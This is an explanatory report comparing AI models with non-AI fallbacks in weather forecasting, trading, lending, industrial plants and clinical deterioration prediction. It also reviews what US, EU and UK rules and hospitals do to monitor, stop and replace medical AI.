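Weather forecasting offers the clearest continuous comparison between an AI system and one without AI. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long run the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), which solves the equations of atmospheric motion. On 25 February 2025, it put a machine-learning model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), into service alongside IFS (ECMWF, 2025). AIFS uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast, so running both uses little more energy than running IFS alone. ECMWF publishes scorecards that compare the current versions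 of the two systems.

Weather forecasters can check their predictions more easily than hospitals can. They learn what the weather was within days, for thousands of places at once. Their forecasts also don't change the weather, whereas a correct clinical warning can lead to treatment that prevents the event it predicted.

Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that AIFS beat IFS on most measures, typically with errors 5–15% lower for forecasts several days ahead. Its rain forecasts were about 10% better, equivalent to between half a day and a day of extra warning. It also located tropical cyclones more accurately, but underestimated their strength. A committee of ECMWF's member states noted that AIFS and similar models had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months. AIFS still beat IFS for many variables, so comparing it only with its own past performance would have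 made it look worse than comparing it with IFS.

Scores averaged over the whole globe can also miss local faults that are obvious on a map. ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* describes how the single-forecast version of AIFS repeatedly predicted rain under clear skies at certain fixed points, including one in the English Fens and one in southern Mongolia. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm. ECMWF traced it to training that had put too much weight on soil moisture, and cut that weight by a factor of 100. The new version, which went live in July 2025, no longer predicted the false rain, but its overall skill was about the same.

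The physics-based system, IFS, has faults too. ECMWF made an emergency fix to the system's soil moisture in May 2025 and later apologised for not telling users sooner (ECMWF, 2025). But ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* still calls IFS indispensable for fine detail, because it works on a 9 km grid and AIFS on a 31 km one.

### Who is better at extremes?

The comparison has been much harder to settle for dangerous weather, when people most need a forecast. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2026 that AI models were worse than the physics-based model at predicting record heat, cold and wind. Other researchers found the opposite. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models and ECMWF's physics-based model on the same forecasts from 2022, and found that which model did best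 depended on the score used.

Suppose the record high for a place is 40°C. One method scores forecasts by their squared error on only the days that broke the record. Another also counts the days when a forecast wrongly predicted a record.

| Forecast | Observed | Penalty if only record days count | Penalty if false alarms count too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39°C | 41°C (missed record) | 4 | 1 |
| 41°C | 39°C (false alarm) | None | 3 |

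With the first method, a forecaster can improve the score by predicting extreme heat too often. The physics-based model predicted extremes more often than the AI models did, and it tended to score better by this method. The AI models missed more records but raised fewer false alarms, so they generally did better by the second method. That method is also biased, since in this example it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss. Biegert and colleagues found that the models differed mainly in calibration, and much less in how well they distinguished extreme days from ordinary ones.

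A hospital can make the same mistake by studying only the patients who deteriorated.

The AI models forecast milder extremes partly because of how they are trained. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C, a model trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 39°C, despite the 50% chance of breaking the 40°C record. A single run of a physics-based model will show one of the two possible days. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrected each model's calibration in the same way before scoring it, and the AI models then gave more informative forecasts of extremes than the physics-based models in most settings.

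An even fairer test compares ensembles, the sets of forecasts each system makes to show the range of possible weather. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for heat in 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts looked, 39–45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2, an AI system from Google.

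But most weather services correct the physics-based forecasts statistically before they use them. After a standard correction, the physics-based ensemble missed 9–16% of records in this way, about as few as the AI. The correction also made the ensemble predict records too often, and WeatherNext 2 still had better overall scores. Even so, comparing the AI with the uncorrected ensemble made its advantage look larger than it would be in practice.

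The AI models' advantage also depends on the kind of weather. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) looked at temperatures and winds far beyond anything seen since 1979. Four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one for heat and cold in almost every test. Their lead grew for heat as the records became more extreme, but shrank for wind. The paper also re-examined an older set of single forecasts and found that changing only the dataset used as the truth could reverse the ranking.

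None of these studies tested AIFS itself. Magnusson (2026), in *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026*, compared it with IFS at London Heathrow and Angers in France. In both cases, AIFS's short-range forecasts were warmer and closer to the observed temperatures. Two places are weak evidence, and over Germany AIFS tended to be too warm. AIFS also produces output only every six hours, so it can't yet give a proper daily maximum, which heat warnings need.

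### The AI forecast needs the physics

AIFS can't completely take over from IFS because it needs IFS to supply its starting conditions. Before each forecast, IFS combines observations with its own physics to produce the analysis, an estimate of the present state of the whole atmosphere. According to Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0*, the vast majority of AI weather systems depend on ECMWF's data for both training and starting conditions.

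Improving the physics-based model can therefore make the AI model's forecasts worse. When ECMWF prepared a major upgrade of IFS for 2026, it tested the existing AIFS on the new analysis, and some of AIFS's temperature errors rose by up to 20% (Clare, Hahner and colleagues, *Implementation of AIFS v2*). ECMWF retrained AIFS and switched both systems to their new versions on the same day, 12 May 2026.

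Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026, *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*) had only five months of trial data from the new IFS. Using those data alone for the last stage of training worked badly, so they mixed them with older data. The new AIFS was much better suited to the upgrade than the old one, but in parts of the Arctic its temperature errors, measured against the IFS analysis, were still 30% higher than before the upgrade. Measured against observations, the AI ensemble was still generally more accurate than the new IFS in the Arctic.

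Hospitals can run the same kind of test on a smaller scale. Before a laboratory changes its equipment or a ward changes its monitors, the hospital can run the existing model on trial data from the new equipment. It should also run NEWS on that data, since NEWS shares some inputs with the model. ECMWF is also trying to remove the dependence. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes research on an AI model that forecasts directly from observations.

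### Stopping a trading program

A faulty trading program can ruin a company within hours. In late July 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest US share traders, installed new software on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth. When the new system went live on 1 August, it reactivated an old function on that server, which kept sending orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than four million trades in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

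The US Securities and Exchange Commission reported in 2013 that Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. The emails were not designed as alarms, and nobody acted on them. Staff later tried to stop the losses by returning to an earlier version, which is a common emergency plan. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, but this made the problem worse because those servers began to run the old function as well.

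Knight also lacked an automatic limit that would have blocked the orders once its exposure became too large. A US rule already required brokers to have such controls, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the case. EU rules that took effect in 2018 go further and require firms with automated trading to have a kill function that can cancel all their open orders at once.

A kill switch suits trading because a firm can usually afford to stop sending orders for an hour. Stopping doesn't undo the damage already done, and Knight still held billions of dollars' worth of shares it had never meant to buy. A ward differs from a trading firm because patients keep deteriorating while the alerts are off.

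### Watching loan models

Banks also use models for slower decisions, such as estimating which borrowers will repay early. For these models, regulators ask for much less than a kill switch. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued in April 2026, recommends ongoing monitoring and comparing models' outputs with real outcomes. It mentions comparison with other models only as one possible way to check a model's design. It doesn't require a non-AI baseline or a fallback, and it doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. The Federal Reserve's introductory letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), says the new guidance replaces the 2011 version. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following the new guidance.

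When mortgage rates fall, many borrowers refinance and pay off their old loans. A model will then predict too few early repayments, even if it still identifies the right borrowers. Hospital models have the same kind of problem. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, November 2026) takes the month's total as given and tests only how well the model identifies the loans that were repaid early.

Suppose a model gives loan A four times the odds of early repayment that it gives loan B, and exactly one of them is repaid early. If the scores are right, the loan repaid early will be A 80% of the time. If the link between scores and repayment has become half as strong, the true odds ratio is √4, or 2, and the loan repaid early will be A 67% of the time. A wave of refinancing that multiplies both loans' odds by the same amount doesn't change these percentages. The method combines such evidence from thousands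 of loans a month into an e-process.

Xu applied it to a sample of 1.3 million US mortgages. In data from 2016 onwards, a monitor of the total number of repayments raised an alarm in January 2018, both for a model retrained every year and for one frozen in 2015. The e-process, which tests whether the link has fallen below a fixed limit, raised no alarm for either model. A separate rule that looks for any change in the link signalled a decline in the frozen model in April 2018. For the retrained model, random variation with an unchanged link could reproduce about 70% of the month-to-month variance in AUROC.

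The test is slow, however. In simulations where the link did weaken, a related version took a median of 45 months to detect the change, compared with 16 for a CUSUM chart. But the CUSUM chart also raised an alarm in 81% of runs in which only the total had changed, by a large amount. The new test missed the target Xu had set in advance, which was to take at most half as long as the best existing method. It also missed a second target, because the version registered in advance raised no alarm for the frozen model in the later data.

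A hospital could use the same idea during a flu season to test whether the patients who deteriorate are still the ones with high scores. But it would probably also want a faster monitor, and treatment would still distort the result by preventing some high-scoring patients from deteriorating.

### Industrial plants

Power stations, waterworks and chemical plants have long kept their safety equipment separate from the computers that run the process. For example, a spring may close a fuel valve if the power or control signal fails, so the valve can reach its safe position without working software.

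In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published joint principles for using AI in industrial plants. The agencies recommend keeping people responsible for safety decisions and designing AI systems so that they can fail without disrupting critical operations. They also recommend that operators plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and that staff keep the skills to run the process by hand. They warn against using large language models to make safety decisions. The document does not test whether plants that follow these recommendations have fewer accidents.

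Stopping is not always safe either. Closing a fuel valve puts out a burner, but switching off a cooling pump can cause an accident. A waterworks has to keep supplying water while engineers look for a fault, so it needs people who can operate the pumps manually.

### Which medical systems could work this way?

Simplex works best where the actual outcome is known quickly, engineers have verified the fallback, and everyone agrees what a safe state is. Some medical devices nearly meet these conditions. Phan and colleagues tested their design on an artificial pancreas, in which a learned controller sets the insulin dose for a person with diabetes.

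The simplest safe action is to pause the insulin, but insulin already in the body keeps lowering blood sugar for hours. Suppose blood sugar must not fall below 70 mg/dL, the insulin already given will lower it by 30, and any the controller gives before the next check could lower it by another 10. The monitor should therefore pause the insulin at 110. Exercise can lower blood sugar further. The pause can't last indefinitely, because a person with type 1 diabetes becomes dangerously ill without insulin.

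Other clinical systems are further from the engineers' conditions.

| System | When the truth arrives | Fallback | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial pancreas | Within minutes, from the next readings | A simple dosing rule | Pausing insulin for a short time |
| Ward deterioration model | Within about a day, but treatment may have changed it | NEWS | None, because patients still need watching |
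| Software that reports normal chest X-rays | Perhaps months or years later | Radiologists, if there are enough | Holding the film for a radiologist, which delays the report |

NEWS is simple, but nobody has verified it in the engineering sense. It misses many patients who deteriorate, so switching to it can only limit the harm, and nobody has proved how much harm could still occur.

A ward can still use part of Simplex for individual patients by checking whether the model has the data it needs to make a prediction. If a patient's latest blood test is too old, the software can show that patient's NEWS instead of the model's score until a new result arrives. The switch takes seconds and doesn't depend on the model's recent performance. This check would detect a missing blood test, but it wouldn't detect that the model had started making worse predictions from valid results.

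## What do regulators require, and what do hospitals do?

A hospital could follow all the laws and policies that now apply to medical AI in the US, the EU and the UK without finding out whether its deterioration model is better than NEWS. Several require someone to monitor the model, and some require a way to stop it, but none requires a continuing comparison with a method that doesn't use AI. They mostly leave manufacturers and hospitals to decide how bad a result has to be before anyone acts.

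### US device law

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress excluded from this definition administrative software, electronic records and some software that gives health professionals advice whose basis they can check themselves.

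Early warning systems are close to this boundary. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. According to the National Law Review, the agency removed most of the language that automatically classified software for time-critical decisions as a device, but at least one such passage remains. The CITI Program, which trains researchers, notes that the guidance still lists sepsis and stroke alerts as devices. The rules are also unclear for tools hospitals build themselves, as Joyce and colleagues point out, so a hospital can't assume that the FDA has reviewed every model on its wards.

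Manufacturers of AI devices, like other device makers, must report serious adverse events and run a quality system. But the quality rules require a manufacturer to verify a device again after release only when its design changes (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). If a model becomes less accurate because the patients have changed, its design is still the same, so these rules don't require the manufacturer to test it again.

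Under section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can order a manufacturer to collect more data on a device already in use. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, report that the agency considers this power limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely. Congress has asked the FDA to report what new powers, if any, it needs to oversee AI devices after launch.

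Since 2022, US law has also allowed a manufacturer to get future changes approved in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their possible effects. For example, a manufacturer might plan to retrain a model every six months and release the new version only if its sensitivity is within two percentage points of the authorised version's. It could then release each passing version without a new application. StarFish Medical's *Understanding the FDA’s New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* stresses that any change outside the plan still needs FDA review.

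The guidance also covers monitoring after an update and returning to an earlier version if the update fails. These provisions are the closest the FDA comes to a stopping rule and a fallback, but the plan is optional and applies only to planned changes. A manufacturer that never updates its model doesn't need a plan, although the model can still drift.

### What the FDA is still considering

*Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World* (2025) is an FDA request for public comment on how to measure AI devices in real use. It asks, among other things, which measures hospitals use, how they divide the work between software and experts, what triggers a closer look, and how they respond when performance declines. The agency was especially interested in methods already in use at scale. It didn't ask specifically about comparing a device with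 a non-AI method or about what takes over when a device stops. The request imposed no requirements, and comments closed on December 1, 2025.

The FDA followed in August 2026 with a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which can produce text and other open-ended output. According to Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper describes three ways to monitor such a device: repeating its benchmark tests periodically, having clinicians review a sample of its work, and checking for drift. The paper also raises the problem that if a device is built on another company's language model, that company may change the model.

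According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA suggests comparing a device's open-ended output with the consensus of a panel of clinicians, or with a median clinician in practice. This comes close to a non-AI baseline, but the FDA suggests it for the evaluation before launch. After launch, repeated benchmark tests would compare the device with the thresholds it met before launch. These tests can show that the device has become worse, but not whether clinicians now do better than it does.

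Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies bring medical software to market, strongly supports the FDA accepting more uncertainty before launch in return for better monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before launch tests one version of the software on one population, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, points out that the FDA has suggested a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

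Whether the trade is safe depends on how quickly monitoring detects harm. In the earlier e-process example, detection took less than two months on the invented wards but 18 months at a small hospital. If the FDA let less-tested devices onto the market, patients at small hospitals could be exposed to a harmful one for much longer, unless hospitals pooled their data.

FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* has no legal force. On the paper's web page, the agency says it is not proposing any change in policy and leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026.

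The FDA has also contracted the patient-safety nonprofit ECRI to develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, ECRI's Marcus Schabacker said on November 18, 2026. Health Data Management reported that he gave no timetable, price or list of hospitals. ECRI (2026) said on December 3 that it will analyse 12 months of performance data from a group of US hospitals, build a public monitoring tool with dashboards, and test selected devices in its laboratory. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices, so the laboratory can test only a small share of them.

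ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months of data collection begin only then, the analysis can't be complete before spring 2028. ECRI's announcement doesn't mention comparing devices with non-AI methods, although the participating hospitals could add NEWS scores fairly easily.

### European and British rules

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is more explicit about stopping a system than the US rules are, but its duties for high-risk AI don't apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need outside assessment, including many medical devices. The European Commission has also proposed that most of these duties no longer apply directly to medical devices.

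Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and use a stop button or something similar to halt them in a safe state. A model that predicts patient deterioration can be halted safely only if there is a working fallback. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be robust and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this, but does not make them mandatory. It also requires manufacturers of systems that keep learning after launch to limit feedback loops, in which a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

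Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers hospitals and other organisations that use high-risk AI systems. They must monitor the system according to the manufacturer's instructions, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and assign trained people with the authority to oversee it. If a hospital has reason to think that using the system may put people at risk, it must inform the manufacturer and the authorities and suspend use. Article 72 requires the manufacturer to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use.

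The duty to suspend has no numerical threshold, so a strict reading might require a hospital to stop using a model after even a weak alarm. In the earlier example of a small hospital, most alarms were false, so stopping after each one would usually take a sound model away from patients. But a hospital that hardly monitors its models will seldom have a reason to suspend one. The Act would work better if regulators explained how strong the evidence must be before a hospital has to suspend a model.

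Article 14 also requires that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system. Luis and colleagues tried to measure this tendency at two NHS trusts. Four readers at each trust looked at 180 chest X-rays over ten sessions in three months, and accepted or rejected an AI product's findings. Agreement with the AI stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. The researchers took the rise as a sign of growing over-reliance, but it could also mean that the readers had learned when the product was right. To tell the two apart, a hospital could include some X-rays on which the AI is known to be wrong and count how often readers accept its wrong findings.

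While the AI Act's duties are on hold, EU device law already applies. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect data on safety and performance throughout a device's life. Their surveillance plan must include indicators and thresholds for reassessing whether the benefits still outweigh the risks. Crossing a threshold leads to a reassessment, but doesn't necessarily mean that use of the device stops. Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices must also update a safety report every one or two years, or whenever necessary for some devices.

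They also have to report a statistically significant rise in incidents if the rise could change the balance of benefit and risk, even when no single incident is serious. Like incident reporting in the US, this can miss a gradual loss of calibration. The separate EU regulation for laboratory tests also requires a report when wrong results become significantly more common than the manufacturer stated. That regulation can cover software that analyses tissue samples.

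EU device law comes a little closer than the other regimes to requiring a non-AI baseline. Manufacturers must consider currently available alternatives in their clinical evaluation and keep the evaluation up to date. For a deterioration model, the evaluation could include published studies of NEWS, but the law doesn't require anyone to run NEWS on the same patients as the model.

Great Britain introduced stricter surveillance rules on June 16, 2025. Manufacturers must follow a surveillance plan and report most serious incidents within 15 days. In England, the DCB0160 standard requires NHS organisations to manage the clinical risks of the health software they use, from installation to retirement. Neither the rules nor the standard sets a limit on how much worse a model may become, and the UK regulator's Airlock workshop could not settle what that limit should be.

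### US government hospitals

The US government has separate rules for the AI its own agencies use. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which covers "high-impact" AI, including many systems for diagnosis and treatment. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them afterwards and train the people who oversee them. They must also provide a fail-safe where practicable, and stop using any system that doesn't meet the minimum requirements unless a senior official grants a waiver.

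The memorandum applies to veterans' hospitals but not private ones. Under it, missing safeguards are a reason to stop using a model, whether or not its performance has declined. A veterans' hospital could therefore have to switch off an accurate model because nobody monitors it. The hospital could also keep using a model that has become worse than a points score, as long as the model is monitored.

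| Regime | Legal status | Continuous monitoring | Non-AI comparison | Stopping rule | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | Binding on manufacturers | Mainly complaints and adverse events; the FDA can order more for some devices | No | No preset rule | No |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Not binding; plans are optional | For planned changes | No | Criteria for rejecting or reversing an update | An earlier version of the model |
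| FDA's 2025 request and 2026 paper | Discussion only | Under consideration | Clinicians suggested as a comparison before launch | FDA asked what should trigger action | No |
| EU AI Act | Binding, but duties for high-risk AI start in 2027 and 2028 | Yes, by manufacturers and hospitals | No | Ability to stop, and duty to suspend if there may be a risk; no numerical threshold | Optional |
| EU device law | Binding on manufacturers | Yes | Alternatives considered, but no continuing comparison | Thresholds for reassessment | No general duty |
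| British surveillance rules | Binding on manufacturers | Yes | No continuing comparison | No performance threshold for stopping | No general duty |
| US policy on high-impact AI | Binding on federal agencies | Yes | No continuing comparison | Stop if required safeguards are missing | Fail-safe where practicable |

### What hospitals do in practice

In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (2024), Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues searched for every published method of monitoring clinical AI. They screened more than 13,000 sources and found 39 that described a measure or statistical method in enough detail to include. A third of these were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine reported testing or using the method in care, not counting trials in shadow mode. The researchers found one guideline, which gave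 limited advice on measures and statistics.

Most of the sources used familiar measures such as AUROC, sensitivity and predictive values, but few explained why. A hospital that copies the most common choice is therefore following habit more than evidence. The review's search ended in November 2023, when the number of papers was growing quickly, so it probably understates what hospitals do now.

*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) is a more recent but smaller study, based on interviews with 21 experts, including doctors, computer scientists and lawyers. Nearly all knew that models can become worse, and many could describe a failure, but people had usually found these failures by chance. An informatics chief at a large academic hospital said that about five years earlier staff had monitored nothing, and that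 their first rule was to check each model at least once a year.

One computer scientist described a hospital laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The system may not have used AI, but an AI model that used its results would have received wrong inputs throughout.

Several professions are involved in running a model, but nobody is clearly responsible for maintaining it, which Owens and colleagues call a responsibility vacuum. Hospitals gain prestige from launching new tools and fear being left behind. They may also avoid looking for failures, because they aren't always liable for harm they didn't know about. In 21 interviews, the researchers found no well-resourced, structured maintenance programme. However, they recruited many participants through personal contacts and recommendations, so the interviews can't show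 how common such programmes are.

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Almost all the studies had involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal system for continuing oversight by clinicians. This doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight was entirely absent after launch, because a study may not mention what the hospital did later, especially if the researchers had finished their work.

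The people responsible for safety are often unsure whether AI errors have occurred. ECRI (2026) surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These percentages are shares of respondents and don't measure how often AI makes errors.

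Joyce and colleagues found no widely adopted practices for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI. They recommend that, before launching a tool, hospitals set safety thresholds and make a plan for pausing it. They also recommend that different teams introduce and oversee the tool. At Duke Health, each tool has a clinical owner and a technical owner, and dashboards track reported problems by severity, tool and location.

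Bryan Health, another US health system, has a more developed process for approving tools than for monitoring them. Five groups, covering areas such as clinical care and security, each have a 12-question assessment for proposed tools. Bryan Health is still working out its criteria for overseeing tools after launch.

### Keeping up with a hundred tools

TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* describes AI use at two large health systems. Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds at least 12 a month. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 uses of AI, about a third of which it developed itself. Its independent assurance laboratory tests higher-risk tools before launch and monitors them afterwards.

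Inova used to track its tools in spreadsheets and written forms. It now uses a commercial platform that it is helping to develop. Inova says the platform's standard sets of measures cover about 95% of what a typical tool needs. Connecting tools to the monitoring part of the platform took roughly six to eight weeks. If each new tool took that long and Inova added 12 a month, its staff would be connecting about 20 at any one time. Mount Sinai is testing whether the same platform can save staff time without making its checks less thorough.

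Both health systems track AI used for very different jobs, including billing and drafting messages, so these totals are not counts of diagnostic models. TechTarget gives no figures for alarms, faults found or tools withdrawn. Its sources are mostly the platform's customers and manufacturer, who have reasons to describe the platform favourably.

Academic hospitals besides Stanford have published their designs. Vanderbilt University Medical Center designed a monitoring system called VAMOS together with the staff who would use it. In 2024, the University of California, San Francisco announced a platform that would continuously track how AI tools affect care.

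Published accounts of these three programmes cover design in much more detail than results. They don't include a comparable set of figures for alarms raised, models changed or retired, and staff hours. Without those figures, another hospital can't estimate what a similar programme would cost or how many faults it would find.

None of these reviews and accounts includes a study showing that monitoring AI improved patients' outcomes. Even the effects of the tools themselves are seldom known. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered prospective trials for only 34 of the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only three devices had been studied for their effect on outcomes such as death or readmission. According to a medical summit report quoted by Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026) in *The Challenge of Evaluating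 AI Products in Healthcare*, such gaps exist because these evaluations are very difficult and often nobody requires them.

### Should the law require monitoring for every model?

Coleman and Pencina, in a paper from the Paragon Health Institute, a US policy group, argue for special surveillance only of devices that are both unpredictable and able to cause medium or serious harm. Pencina is also Duke Health's chief data scientist. They define a device as unpredictable if it can give different outputs for the same input, either immediately or after a long interval. Other devices would stay under the general safety rules.

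One proposal is to periodically retest devices whose outputs can change as they take in new data. The tests could reuse the manufacturer's original test data and would become less frequent for devices that stayed stable. If a device's design makes its output vary, hospitals would instead collect its errors, safety events and signs of decline from patient records. A shared registry would then compare results across hospitals without revealing individual patients' data.

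Cost is the strongest reason for limiting surveillance. If clinicians checked 50 cases a month for each tool and spent ten minutes on each case, monitoring 100 tools would take about 830 hours a month, or roughly five full-time jobs. Checking only the 20 riskiest tools would take one full-time job. A large academic hospital might be able to afford five extra staff, but a rural hospital probably couldn't, and might give up useful tools if the law required that much work. Coleman and Pencina also worry that expensive rules would delay new devices and widen the gap between rich and poor hospitals.

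Their proposal defines unpredictability too narrowly. It counts a model with fixed weights as predictable because the same inputs always produce the same score. The first version of Epic's sepsis model was predictable in this sense, yet it ranked patients poorly at Michigan. EuroSCORE is also a fixed formula, and its calibration still worsened. The proposal could leave such models to the general safety rules, which often miss gradual decline.

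Retesting a device on its original data has a similar weakness, because it can't detect a change in the patients. But Coleman and Pencina allow for extra tests on hospitals' own data, and their registry could identify hospitals where a device performs unusually badly. The extra tests and the registry would be more useful if they covered every high-harm model, whether or not its outputs vary.

A better rule would require some monitoring of every clinical model and base the amount on the harm it could do. Joyce and colleagues similarly suggest user feedback and occasional reviews for low-risk tools, and closer oversight for others. The FDA's news release on its 2026 paper also describes the possible approaches as "risk-proportionate". For a deterioration model, the minimum could be a weekly count of alerts and a NEWS score for each patient.

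### Manufacturer or hospital?

The FDA's 2026 paper would make manufacturers responsible for monitoring, according to MedTech Dive, although hospitals, clinicians and insurers might have a role. It makes sense to start with the manufacturer because it knows when the software changes, can compare results from many hospitals and can fix a fault for all of them. It also earns money from the product, so it can pay for monitoring more easily than a small hospital.

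Coleman and Pencina argue that legal risk gives manufacturers a reason to take part even if the law doesn't require it. In the US, a manufacturer can sometimes avoid liability when a doctor who understood a device's risks chose to use it, but they argue that this defence wouldn't apply to complex AI whose workings a doctor can't assess. Legal risk could also discourage a manufacturer from looking for faults, since records of a known problem may help patients who sue. Joyce and colleagues therefore suggest that lawmakers protect organisations from some liability when they share information about AI safety. This protection would have to be narrow enough for patients to still seek compensation for harm.

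Manufacturers usually lack the data for the comparison with NEWS, because the hospital holds the records of scores, treatment and outcomes. The hospital also decides how nurses respond to alerts and whether they are ready to work without the alerts. If the law made only the manufacturer responsible, perhaps nobody would check whether a model that works well elsewhere has become worse than the local alternative.

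Making hospitals do all the monitoring would also fail, because many have too few cases or staff to detect a decline in a tool's performance. The American College of Radiology already runs a registry that collects results for certain AI tools from many hospitals and reports back to each one. A registry like this gives small hospitals access to pooled data and doesn't depend on the manufacturer to report poor results.

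The law could divide monitoring according to who has the information. Manufacturers would test every update, announce changes and compare results between hospitals. Hospitals would compare the model with their own fallback and have the authority to stop it. Small hospitals could send their data to a registry for statistical analysis. The EU's AI Act already divides monitoring between manufacturers and hospitals, but the hospital's share depends on the manufacturer's instructions. If those instructions don't mention the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), for example, the Act doesn't require the hospital to compare the model with it.
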